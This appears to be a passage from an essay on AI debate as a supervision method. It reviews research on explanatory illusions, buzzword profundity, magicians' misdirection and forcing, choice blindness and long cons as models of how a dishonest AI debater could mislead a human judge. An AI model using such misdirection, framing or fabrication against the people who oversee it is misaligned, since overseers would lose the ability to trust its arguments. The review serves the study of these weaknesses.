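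Arguments that exploit a judge's weaknesses may favor the false side of a debate. A liar can invent whatever the judge would find most convincing, while an honest debater has to work with the facts. An honest debater may also refuse to flatter or mislead the judge, and then only the false side uses exploits, however many arguments each side writes. A side that expects to lose also has a reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a player who is behind may start a large, risky fight because only winning counts. A misleading argument could be the same kind of gamble. They suggest that a judge could award graded scores instead of a simple win, which would penalize gambles that lower a debater's average result.

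Arguments for true claims may also have more room to improve than arguments for false ones. Searching for a better argument for a true claim can turn up a clearer proof or a decisive fact, which improves the argument itself rather than just exploiting the judge's errors. A false claim has no sound proof, and each fabrication used to defend it gives the opponent something else to check.

Khan and colleagues found some support for this. In their debates, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew as the debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when training, rather than selection, made both debaters more persuasive.

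However, the lone advisers in Khan and colleagues' experiment showed the opposite pattern. Those defending wrong answers gained more from selection than those defending correct ones. The researchers suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

The rules also helped the debater arguing for the right answer. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. Khan and colleagues expect that without this check, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right. The models were also far weaker than today's, and training had inclined them towards honesty. The result is good evidence that the debater with the right answer can have an advantage when the judge can rely on verified evidence. It is much weaker evidence about disputes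 over how to interpret the evidence.

### Can a reflective adult be fooled this way?

A sceptic can accept the image results and still deny that a reflective adult has hidden weaknesses of this kind. Adults notice when an argument leads somewhere absurd, and can reject the conclusion before they have found the flaw. They can also ask other people or wait a day before deciding. Lawyers, preachers and salespeople have looked for irresistible arguments for thousands of years, and nobody seems to have found one that works on everyone.

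The image results don't settle this in the sceptic's favour, since Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether unhurried people are robust or ordinary networks are poor surrogates for them. Past persuaders may likewise have failed because their methods were weak, since they could try only a few versions on each audience and had no model of the listener to practise on. An optimizer also only has to change one judge's answer to one question, and in the selection model a small search was enough to do that.

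A judge who refuses to follow any argument to a surprising conclusion has a real defence against being misled, but will also reject the correct arguments. Such a judge is of little use for supervising systems with more knowledge than the judge has.

Reflection helps to the extent that it removes the judge's errors. Rereading catches slips but may not catch a false assumption that the judge makes every time. In the selection model, if reflection halved the typical size of the judge's errors, the number of candidates the false side needs to catch up would rise from 30 to nearly 20,000. Exploits would be much harder to find, but not impossible. If reflection removed nearly all of the error, the sceptic would be right for practical purposes.

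The disagreement is therefore about how much error remains after a careful person has thought an argument through, which experiments with pictures can't measure. On a related question, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2019 proposal by Irving and Askell that debate improves on a judge's own abilities only if the judge is good enough to begin with. It concludes that experiments with people are needed to find out whether human judges are good enough.

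## False understanding and statements that only sound profound

Most people stop thinking an argument through once they feel they understand it. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, distinguishes this feeling from understanding itself, which is an ability. Someone who understands a car's brakes can say what would happen if the fluid leaked, and might be able to repair them. The feeling is useful because it tells people when they know enough to move on, but they can have it without the ability. A judge who gets the feeling too early will stop checking, even if they have time left.

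### How psychologists measure the illusion

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this error the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They first taught participants to rate their own understanding from 1 to 7, using a crossbow as the example. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener, and explained in writing, step by step, how four of them work. They rated themselves again after each explanation, and again after answering a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer. Finally, they read a short expert explanation and re-rated how much they had known at the start.

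The ratings fell as people went through these steps, and Ylikoski notes that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. Warning people that they would be tested did not prevent the drop, according to a passage from Rozenblit and Keil quoted in Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding*. The first study had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the effect again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

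Rozenblit and Keil also asked people about facts such as the capitals of countries, procedures such as cooking pasta, and stories such as the plots of films. Ratings for procedures did not fall, and ratings for facts and stories fell much less than those for devices. This suggests that people don't simply overrate themselves at everything. Someone who tries to name a capital knows at once whether they can, but a person can picture a zipper clearly without noticing that they don't know what the slider does to the teeth.

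The illusion may also extend to arguments, though these experiments didn't test that. An argument resembles a device in that its conclusion depends on steps a reader can pass over without noticing a gap.

### Why people overrate what they understand

Rozenblit and Keil proposed several causes of false understanding, which Ylikoski reviews. People can work out much of how an object works by looking at it, and they mistake this for remembered knowledge. They also confuse levels of explanation. Someone who learns that brakes stop a car feels a rush of insight and assumes they also know what the brake lines and pads do. Explanations have no obvious end, so it's hard for people to test whether they know one. People also rarely explain things, so they have few past failures to learn from.

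The wording of the question matters too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, people may at first rate how well they can use a zipper, then discover that the experimenter meant how the zipper works.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this on 83 students, using a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. They gave some students the original instructions and told the others from the start to rate how well they understood the physical workings. With the second wording, the illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper. A good part of the original drop in ratings therefore seems to come from a change in what people thought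 they were rating. A judge can still make the same mistake with an argument, by knowing what it concludes and thinking they understand why the conclusion follows.

Another popular explanation is that people can't easily separate what they know from what others know. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson describes an experiment with made-up natural phenomena. People rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they heard that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to get, even though they had learned nothing about how it worked.

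Wilson also lists regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when people rate again. This is a poor explanation of a fall in the average itself. Let $\mu$ be the group's average rating and $r$ the correlation between first and second ratings. Someone who first gives the rating $x_1$ will on average give

$$\mu + r\,(x_1 - \mu)$$

the second time. High ratings come down, low ones go up, and the average stays at $\mu$. Regression would lower the average only if the experimenters had picked out devices that people had rated highly, and they normally choose the devices beforehand.

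### Doubting one thing after explaining another

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again. Their ratings also fell for the five devices they had not explained. This doesn't fit well with the usual account, which is that explaining a zipper shows people the gaps in their knowledge of zippers.

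A second experiment, with 327 people, added a group who typed a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings of the devices also fell, by about half as much as the ratings of people who had explained something. The pattern was the same in a third experiment, with 264 people and topics including zippers, snow and trade with China.

Meyers and colleagues suggest that ratings in the copying group may have dropped because first ratings on this kind of scale tend to be high, and because people who are asked the same question twice may assume their first answer was wrong. They also note that control groups in earlier studies usually showed no drop, so the figure of one half may not apply to every version of the task. Still, the drop in the copying group means that a fall in ratings is weak evidence about explaining when a study has no comparison group.

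Wilson's experiments support the finding that doubt spreads from things people have tried to explain to things they haven't. People rated their understanding of twelve devices and explained six, and their ratings fell even further for the six they had not explained. In a second experiment, the effect partly lasted for a week and extended to devices that were new to the participants. Trying to explain something makes people more modest about their understanding, but this modesty seems fairly general, so a person who feels less sure of an argument after explaining it has not necessarily found anything wrong with it.

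### Do people moderate their politics when they have to explain a policy?

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether this modesty extended to opinions. They asked 198 Americans, recruited online, about six policies, including a flat tax and a carbon emissions trading system. After people tried to explain how a policy works, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

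Fernbach and colleagues measured how extreme a position was by its distance from the middle of a seven-point scale, from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who stated their position both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Because some of them might have softened their answer only out of embarrassment at a poor explanation, the other 111 people stated a position only after explaining, and they averaged 1.19.

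In a second experiment, 112 people either explained how a policy works or listed reasons for their view of it. Only explaining made positions more moderate. The difference between the two groups was borderline significant. Fernbach and colleagues report $p < 0.05$, but the test statistic they give, $F(1,110) = 3.90$, corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.051.

In the third experiment, 92 people could give a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the issue. Those with strong views were less likely to donate if they had explained the policy than if they had listed reasons.

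The political effect has not replicated. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications with much larger samples. Two of them, with 306 and 405 people, repeated the comparison between explaining and listing reasons, and the third, with 343, repeated the donation experiment. People again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions did not become more moderate. FORRT's catalogue of replications also lists a failed replication by Walker and colleagues (2023), who found that people took more extreme positions when they had to set out their understanding of a policy.

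The only remaining finding from the 2013 study is the drop in how well people feel they understand a policy, and some of that drop may come from answering the same question twice. People can evidently admit that they don't know how a policy works and still support it just as strongly. That may be reasonable if they support it because of their values or because they trust someone who has studied it. It is more worrying in a judge, whose verdict should depend on the argument.

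### Sentences assembled from buzzwords

In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues studied sentences with nothing to understand. They use "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean talk that someone produces without caring whether it is true. Their sentences came from two websites that put impressive words together at random in grammatical order, producing sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena".

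About 280 Canadian students rated ten such sentences from 1, "not at all profound", to 5, "very profound". The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about a quarter of the students averaged 3 or more. A person's average rating is their score on the researchers' Bullshit Receptivity scale.

Students with higher scores on the scale tended to do worse on tests of analytic thinking. One of them, the Cognitive Reflection Test, uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. The correlation was around −0.3, so analytic thinking accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in scores on the scale. Higher scorers also tended to hold more religious and paranormal beliefs.

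To check whether some people just call everything profound, later studies in the same paper added ordinary motivational sayings, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and plain statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". Thinking style was less strongly linked to how profound people found these. People who did better on the reasoning tests also distinguished more sharply between the sayings and the random sentences, which general scepticism would not explain.

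Dalton (2016) objected that a reader may find real meaning in a sentence that nobody meant anything by. Some traditions use puzzling sayings for this purpose, and reflecting on one may lead to a worthwhile thought. Pennycook and colleagues replied that their term describes how someone produced a sentence, not what readers make of it. They agreed that some readers find such sentences profound, but offered further evidence against the idea that reflective people are more inclined to do so.

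The reply settles the definition, but Dalton's point still limits what the ratings show. There is no answer key for how profound a statement is, so a high rating is not clearly a mistake. The same difficulty arose with the altered photographs. The ratings do show that wording can seem deep even when no author had anything to convey. Such wording passes the rough test for an exploit, since either side of a dispute could use it equally well. These studies didn't address whether it would lead anyone to a wrong verdict on a factual question.

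*Bullshit Makes the Art Grow Profounder* (Turpin et al., 2019) is closer to an experiment on persuasion. The researchers showed people abstract pictures with randomly generated titles such as *The Deaf Echo*, with plain titles such as *Canvas 8*, or with no title. Only the random titles made the pictures seem more profound. The researchers varied the titles but not the pictures, so a taste for abstract art can't explain the difference.

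Researchers have also used the scale outside North America. Čavojová and colleagues (2019) found that people with higher scores in Slovakia and Romania also tended to hold other poorly founded beliefs. In a sample of 985 Swedish adults, Nilsson and colleagues (2019) found higher scores among social conservatives, but voters for the left-wing green party scored highest. The scale thus seems to measure something that exists in several countries and is not confined to one political camp.

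All these sentences were generated at random, with no search for the most impressive ones. An optimizer could sample thousands and keep the best, as in the selection model of the previous section. It could also place one vague but impressive sentence at the weak step of an otherwise clear argument, which the random generators can't do. A judge who followed the rest of the argument would feel strongly that they had followed that step too.

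### Explanations written by AI systems

Several of the proposed causes would apply to an AI system that explains things fluently on request. Readers who can get any explanation in seconds may mistake it for knowledge they already have. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as outside information becomes easier to get, and adds that a shallow explanation can pass for a deep one when people trust its source. It argues for these claims without measuring either effect. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people are especially likely to overrate their understanding while someone is explaining something to them, because they grasp what happens and assume they have also grasped why.

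In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models together with explanations. People overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Length has nothing to do with truth, and a debater can easily add it unless the rules set a limit.

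In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT. They scored about three points better than people usually do without help, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Both studies measured confidence in an answer or a score. People can be overconfident in an answer without believing that they understand the reasons for it, so neither study directly shows that fluent text makes people think they understand more than they do.

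Chromik and colleagues (2021) tested people's sense of understanding an AI system in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. They gave people without technical training a series of explanations, each showing how much various factors had contributed to one of the system's predictions. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants formed an idea of how the whole system worked from these single cases, and they rated their understanding lower after the researchers had examined it. The explanations were tables of numbers, not fluent prose, so a persuasive text might be more or less effective at creating an illusion of understanding.

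*Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found that people thought they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, largely because they overrated their understanding of the doctor. They knew they didn't understand the algorithm well. An AI system that explains itself in ordinary language could remove that useful caution, even if nobody designs its explanations to mislead.

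### Having judges explain the argument back

Making judges write out an argument in their own words before they decide might not change which side they pick, though the experiments give some reason to expect that it would lower their confidence. A judge in a debate compares two arguments, and if doubt spreads as widely as Meyers and colleagues found, confidence in both will fall. A judge who rated their understanding of one side's argument at 6 and the other's at 4 might say 5 and 3 after writing them out, and would still pick the same winner.

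With a single adviser, general doubt acts like a higher threshold for accepting an argument. In the selection model, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 improved the accuracy of a judge whose adviser had picked the best of 30 arguments. If the adviser had written only one, the same change would make the judge reject 84 percent of arguments for true answers, and overall accuracy would fall from 84 to 58 percent. Extra doubt therefore helps only if the judge knows roughly how much is needed. It may also make people less receptive to good arguments. The thesis *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (Humiston and Rand, 2023) reports such an effect in its title.

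Explaining back is a more promising test when someone else marks the explanation. Rozenblit and Keil's diagnostic question worked this way, since a participant who didn't know the mechanism could not answer it. Ylikoski's view of understanding suggests asking a judge which step would fail if a particular assumption were false, or what we would expect to see if the other side were right. A judge who only feels that they understand should do badly on such questions, even if their summary reads well.

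A summary alone is easier to fake, and the person giving it may be fooled too. Someone who rates "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" as profound can probably say what it means to them, and Dalton would add that the meaning may be a good one. A judge who interprets a debater's argument this way has filled a gap in it without noticing, and the verdict then depends on a step that the debater never supplied.

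The marker also needs to know the right answers. Rozenblit and Keil could give their participants an expert's account of the zipper, but Ylikoski points out that working scientists often have no such account and have to rely on colleagues whose fields they can't assess. A judge supervising a system that knows more than any available expert would have the same problem. The opposing debater could set the questions instead, and would be motivated to find the step that the judge had only seemed to follow. None of the experiments described here measured whether explaining back, with or without a marker, makes verdicts more accurate.

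## Magic and misdirection

Magicians have spent centuries looking for actions and words that lead an audience to a false conclusion, whereas nobody tuned the random sentences in those experiments to be as impressive as possible. Magicians test a method on live audiences, keep it if it works and change it if somebody sees through it. Zaghi-Lara, Gea and colleagues (2019), in *Playing magic tricks to deep neural networks untangles human deception*, write that magicians learned through this trial and error how to take over attention, memory and instinctive decisions. The search is slow, but magicians run it directly on people, so they need no surrogate model. Many tricks also raise a question with a definite answer, such as which hand holds the coin.

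Psychologists have since tested many tricks in the laboratory. *Magic and cognition* (De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with a median of 50 participants. Studies this small can show that a trick works, but they give only a rough idea of how often it works.

Magicians, like optimizers, can find something that works without a correct explanation of why it works. Their theories about their tricks have held up less well than the tricks themselves. One experiment in the review found that a vanishing coin was less convincing when viewers could see the performer's face, which is supposed to draw attention away from the hands. In another, the magician's patter made no reliable difference to whether people noticed a mark on a card.

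### How misdirection works

Misdirection means steering spectators away from the real cause of what they see. Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues (2014), in *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection*, sort its methods by the mental process they interfere with: perception, memory or reasoning. To work out a trick, a spectator has to notice the secret action, remember it and understand what it was for:

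$$P(\text{solve}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{remember} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{understand} \mid \text{remember}).$$

A spectator must succeed at all three steps to solve the trick, so if each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, the spectator would solve it only 51 percent of the time.

Most misdirection of perception works through attention. A magician can control where people direct their attention, for example by making eye contact and asking a question. Timing matters too, because people relax after a joke or at the end of a trick, and are often inattentive before they think a trick has begun. A magician can also use up people's attention by having them count the face cards in a deal. Other methods hide something from view, as when the magician turns sideways to cover a hand going into a pocket.

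Misdirection of memory makes spectators forget or misremember what they saw. A delay between the secret action and its result gives them time to forget the action. The magician can also recap the trick falsely, for example by saying that the spectator shuffled the cards when the magician did. In one experiment that Kuhn and colleagues cite, people who were told that a bent spoon was still bending later remembered seeing it bend as it lay on a table.

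A spectator can notice and remember everything a magician does and still misunderstand it. In the Egg Bag trick, the magician makes an egg vanish from a cloth bag while pretending to sneak it under one arm. The audience watches the arm, but the egg is in a secret compartment of the bag. Magicians also exploit assumptions, such as the belief that nobody would spend months preparing a small trick.

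*Problems with the mapping of magic tricks* objects that this taxonomy is only another way of arranging fuzzy concepts, and that magicians can perform a single trick by hundreds of methods. The three categories don't predict which tricks will work, but they help in comparing an audience with a judge. A judge with a written transcript can reread whatever they missed or forgot, which removes much of the opportunity to misdirect perception and memory. A transcript protects much less against misdirected reasoning.

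### Looking at the coin and missing the switch

People can miss a change in an object while looking straight at it. In *The penny drops*, Smith, Lamont and Henderson showed 26 students three videos of a magician's hands passing coins back and forth and dropping them on a table. The students had to guess whether each coin would land heads or tails. Once in each video, the magician swapped the coin for a different one while a hand covered it for about a third of a second. An eye tracker confirmed that everyone looked at the coin the whole time it was on screen.

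The students then watched the videos again without having to guess. Twenty-one had not reported every switch, so the researchers finally told them that the coins changed and asked them to look for the change.

| Switch | Missed at first viewing | Missed at second viewing | Missed when told to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British 1p to 2p | 100% | 81% | 43% |
| British 50p to 10p | 88% | 54% | 10% |
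| US quarter to half dollar | 96% | 54% | 10% |

The 50p coin has corners and the 10p is round, so the difference was easy to see. Smith and colleagues conclude that people can attend to an object without taking in all its features. After the first two viewings, the researchers asked only whether the students had noticed "anything else", so a student who saw a switch but thought it unimportant would have counted as missing it. But most students were shocked to learn that the coins had changed, which suggests they had missed it.

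In *Blinded by magic*, Barnhart and Goldinger (2014) used a better measure by asking people where a coin was after they watched a video of a trick. In the video, a magician covers the coin with one napkin and lays a second napkin nearby. While the magician shows the inside of a cup to the camera, the coin slides across the table in full view for about half a second and ends up under the second napkin. Of 33 people who saw this video first, 18 missed the movement and gave the wrong location. People who missed it spent more of that half-second looking at the cup than those who noticed it.

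### Warnings, second viewings and knowing the secret

Telling people to watch closely may not be enough for them to spot a trick. In *Don't be fooled!* (Kuhn, Teszka and colleagues, 2016), a magician asked a question and made eye contact while a playing card visibly changed colour. People told to keep their attention on the cards looked less at the magician's face. But most people still missed the change, and where they looked made no difference to whether they noticed it.

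Specific knowledge of a trick works better. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that people who knew a trick's method beforehand were significantly more likely to spot it. The coin-switch results are consistent with this, although those students had also seen the videos twice by the time they knew what to look for.

How much a second viewing helps depends on the trick. Barnhart and Goldinger describe a live experiment from 2005 in which a magician dropped a cigarette into his lap in plain sight. Only two of 20 people saw it fall the first time, but all 20 did the second time. In their own experiment, six of the 33 people still missed the sliding coin on a second viewing, even though those who had answered wrongly knew they had made a mistake. Because a second viewing can expose the method, one of magicians' main rules is never to repeat an effect with the same one.

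Many magicians also believe that repeating an innocent version of an action makes people less likely to notice the deceptive version. Barnhart and Goldinger tested this by showing another 34 people three videos in which the coin stayed put, asking each time where it was. When the coin moved in the fourth video, only six of them missed it, so practice with harmless examples protected people in this case. The researchers think these people had learned that they only needed to track the coin. They may also have lost interest in the cup.

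A trick can keep some of its effect on people who know the secret. Some tricks rely on the way the visual system fills in the hidden part of an object, and De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that such illusions can persist when the viewer knows the method. In *The Illusion of Absence in Magic Tricks*, people still rated tricks as rather magical after discovering how they worked, perhaps because the simplicity of the secret surprised them. By then they knew what had happened, just as someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines knows that they are equal.

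A false explanation can make a trick harder to work out. In another experiment in the review, people heard a single unlikely and false explanation of a card trick. The real secret was that all the cards were identical. When the researchers invited people to look for a different explanation, 80 percent failed to find the real one and assumed that there was nothing simpler.

### Choices that only feel free

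Magicians also steer spectators' choices, a technique they call forcing. A force controls either what the spectator chooses or what follows from the choice, while the spectator feels free. Kuhn and colleagues leave forcing out of their taxonomy because they don't count it as misdirection.

*Would you be impressed* gives an example of the second kind. The magician, who wants to keep the red cards, asks, "Which color is safe: red or black?" If the spectator says red, the magician treats the red cards as safe from being discarded. If the spectator says black, the magician treats the black cards as safe from being picked. Either way, the magician discards the black cards. The spectator answers freely, but the magician decides what the answer means only after hearing it. People still believe they had a free choice even when they see such a trick several times.

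Other forces make one choice more likely. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, cite the psychologist Alfred Binet's 1894 observations. When magicians laid three objects in a row, most people took the middle one, probably because it was easiest to grasp. Binet thought magicians exploited a kind of mental laziness. *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* similarly explains that magicians want fast, automatic answers and give spectators no time to reflect.

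*Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose* describes a visual force, in which the magician riffles through a deck and asks a spectator to remember one card. The magician can favour a card by leaving it in view slightly longer. *A framework for using magic to study the mind* reports that this can strongly affect which card people choose even when they are unaware of it, whereas images flashed too briefly to see have only small effects. In one study that De Lucas and Duñabeitia review, people influenced by a force gave reasons for their choices that felt genuine to them but had nothing to do with what had affected their choice.

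A trick's success on stage is a poor guide to how well a force influences a spectator's choice. For example, a magician might ask someone to name a number from 1 to 4 and then produce a matching prediction. If the magician has hidden four predictions and shows only the right one, the trick succeeds every time without influencing the choice. A magician who uses an unreliable force can also prepare other endings in case it fails. A debater has less room to do this because they have to defend one answer to the end.

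Spectators also have no reason to prefer one card to another, so a small influence can decide their choice, as it did when people chose between two altered photographs. A judge who has evidence for one answer should be harder to steer. The question about the "safe" colour is more relevant to debate, since a debater could win agreement to a vague statement and define it later. An opponent can prevent this by asking for a definition first.

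### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a magician's card switch to test whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. Participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked them to explain their choice, but on three trials secretly handed them the other one.

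In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants chose between faces and were then shown the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to detect 87 percent of these swaps at the time, and 70 percent remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

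*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) extended the method to politics during a Swedish general election. The researchers surveyed people on issues that divided the left and right coalitions, used sleight of hand to change their answers to match the opposing side, and asked them to explain their views. People detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and the researchers reported that voting intentions also shifted.

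*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such shift in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the change. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that giving people false feedback about their survey answers could make them see themselves as more open to the competing candidate, at least briefly.

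People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this on a computer with colour photographs, swapping eight choices for each of 41 people. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time. When later asked to pick out the swapped pairs, they identified 83 percent of the ones they had not reported and wrongly picked only about 3 percent of the unswapped pairs. Their pupils also widened, a sign of surprise, at swaps they did not report. Ten people never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten had still given reasons for "choosing" the wrong picture.

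The evidence was weaker in a second experiment, which, like many earlier studies, used black-and-white faces. The 23 participants later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had not reported. But they identified only 53 percent of the swaps they had reported, so the memory test clearly missed many that people had noticed. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments with sleight of hand, where people who notice a swap must doubt either their memory or the experimenter. Some choice blindness is probably real, but the 87 percent figure probably overstates it.

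It is unclear whether people detect more swaps when the choice matters to them. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which people caught nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. But in their own first experiment, offering some participants a better chance in a prize draw made no clear difference to how many swaps they reported. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports in its title that personal relevance made no difference in those age groups.

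There is no right answer about which face is more attractive, so the participants' error in these experiments is about which face they chose earlier. A debater could exploit this kind of error by misstating what the judge has already accepted, though a written record would expose the misstatement. It is harder to fix the problem of judges staying silent, because a judge who notices something odd but assumes it is part of the procedure will not report it unless asked.

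### Showing magic to a neural network

Zaghi-Lara and colleagues tried to separate tricks that rely on expectation from those that rely on the limits of human attention. They filmed a professional magician performing short coin tricks without speech, and tracked the coins with DeepLabCut, a program that learns to follow objects in video. A person marked the coins in a small share of the frames. When a coin was out of sight, she clicked where she thought it was, and the program learned to make similar predictions.

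Two of the five main tricks fooled both people and the network. In these, the coin was hidden for most of the sleight of hand, and both people and the network judged it to be in a closed fist that was empty. The other three fooled only people. One had too much happening at once for people to follow, but the network processed every part of each frame. Another drew people's attention away from a coin that the magician placed on the table in plain view. In the last, the magician picked up coins with both hands, and people assumed that each hand took one, which the network had not learned to assume.

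The researchers also asked the magician to do one trick badly. A person could then see the coin fly between the hands, but the network missed it because the coin was edge-on and looked like a rod.

The demonstration used a handful of tricks. The researchers relied on their own classification of the tricks and did not measure how many spectators each one fooled. They also trained the network on frames from the same videos it then tracked. The two shared failures are less surprising than they sound, because a person had taught the network to place the hidden coin in the fist.

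Still, the comparison shows why the choice of surrogate matters. An optimizer that tested tricks on this network could find ones that exploit the expectations the network had copied from people, but it would miss ones that depend on overloading or diverting human attention. Similarly, an AI assistant that helps a judge could catch events that people overlook, but it might repeat people's mistakes if it learned from their answers.

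### How a judge differs from an audience

People who go to a magic show have agreed to be fooled, and many don't want to know the secret. Zaghi-Lara and colleagues describe the good spectator as one who gives in to the experience instead of analysing it. Performers encourage this. For example, the card magician Lennart Green pretends to be clumsy so that people have less reason to look for expert sleight of hand. A judge trying to catch a deception should do better than such an audience, although magicians have also fooled scientists who were trying to catch them.

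A magician also controls the props, the viewing angle and the pace, and can refuse to repeat anything. Debate rules can remove most of these advantages by letting the judge reread, pause and ask questions. A debater still chooses which facts to bring up and how to frame them, and this may be enough to misdirect the judge's reasoning.

In a magic show, no rival magician points out the trick. The closest these experiments came was the final viewing of the coin videos, when the researchers told people what to look for. About 90 percent then saw the two easier switches, but 43 percent still missed the hardest one. An opponent in a debate would first have to find the trick without help. If the opponent accused the debater of the wrong trick, the judge might stop looking for the real one, as most people did after hearing a false explanation of the identical cards.

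## Confidence tricks and deceived investigators

Unlike a magician's audience, a swindler's victims have not agreed to be fooled. We know about them from case reports and official statistics, which leave out any fraud that nobody discovered, such as one whose victim blamed the loss on bad luck. Most failed attempts also go unrecorded. These sources can therefore show how swindlers have deceived people, but not how often their attempts succeed.

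### The long con

*The Big Con* (1940), by David Maurer, is the classic description of professional swindling. Maurer was a professor of English who came to the subject by studying con men's slang. The swindles he describes took days or weeks, and the con men tried to take all the money the victim could raise.

One member of the gang befriended a wealthy traveller and introduced him to a partner, who told him about a dishonest way to make money, such as betting on a race whose result the gang supposedly knew. The victim made a small bet and won, a stage that con men called the convincer. The gang then worked out how much money he had, sent him home to fetch it, and took it in a final play. *Con artist terminology* (2021) quotes a later writer who stresses that emotional trust came before any mention of a scheme. By the end, the victim had invested so much that he largely persuaded himself.

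The final play took place in a "big store", a fake betting room or broker's office where everything the victim could see or check belonged to the swindlers. According to the passage from Maurer quoted in biblio-excerptise, the gang furnished it with great care and took it down after each victim.

The convincer worked because it looked like a fair test. In general, a result should change someone's mind only as far as it is more likely under one explanation than the other:

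$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{payout})}{P(\text{con} \mid \text{payout})} = \frac{P(\text{payout} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{payout} \mid \text{con})} \times \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{con})} .$$

Both a real scheme and a con would pay out on a small bet, because the gang running a con wanted the victim to come back with more money. The first ratio on the right is therefore close to 1, and the payout was almost no evidence of whether the scheme was real.

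The last stages of a confidence trick kept the fraud quiet. *The Big Con* (2023), an online essay about Maurer's book, describes gangs that staged a killing with chicken blood, so that the victim fled, believing he was an accomplice to murder. They also paid the local police, who insisted in return that the gangs never cheat local people. Healy (2002), in *Cooling the Mark Out*, recounts the sociologist Erving Goffman's description of a gentler method, in which swindlers consoled the victim until he accepted his loss and went home.

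The better a gang handled these stages, the less likely its cons were to appear in any public record. Maurer got around this by talking to the con men themselves, though they may have exaggerated their skill.

### Seven principles from filmed scams

Stajano and Wilson (2009), in *Understanding scam victims*, looked for what different scams have in common and proposed seven principles, each describing something about the victim that a swindler can rely on. Stajano is a computer security researcher, and Wilson recreated scams on unsuspecting people for the BBC television programme *The Real Hustle*. They published a shorter, peer-reviewed version in 2011.

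| Principle | What it relies on in the victim |
|---|---|
| Distraction | People miss what happens outside whatever holds their interest |
| Social compliance | People are used to obeying anyone who seems to have authority |
| Herd | A risk seems acceptable when others appear to be taking it too |
| Dishonesty | People who have done something wrong themselves are reluctant to seek help |
| Deception | People assume that things and other people are what they seem |
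| Need and greed | People who badly want something are easier to steer |
| Time | People reason less when a decision seems urgent |

The long con used nearly all of these. For example, the other customers in the big store were accomplices, and the victim could hardly complain to the police about a bet he had believed was rigged.

The list of seven principles is a useful set of categories, but it doesn't establish how much each principle contributes. Scams recreated for television show that a method can work on somebody, but they have no comparison group to show what would have happened without the time pressure or the accomplices. The number of principles isn't firm either, since Schneier's *The Psychology of Being Scammed* lists six from an early version, and the "deception" principle covers almost everything a swindler does.

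### Who loses money to fraud

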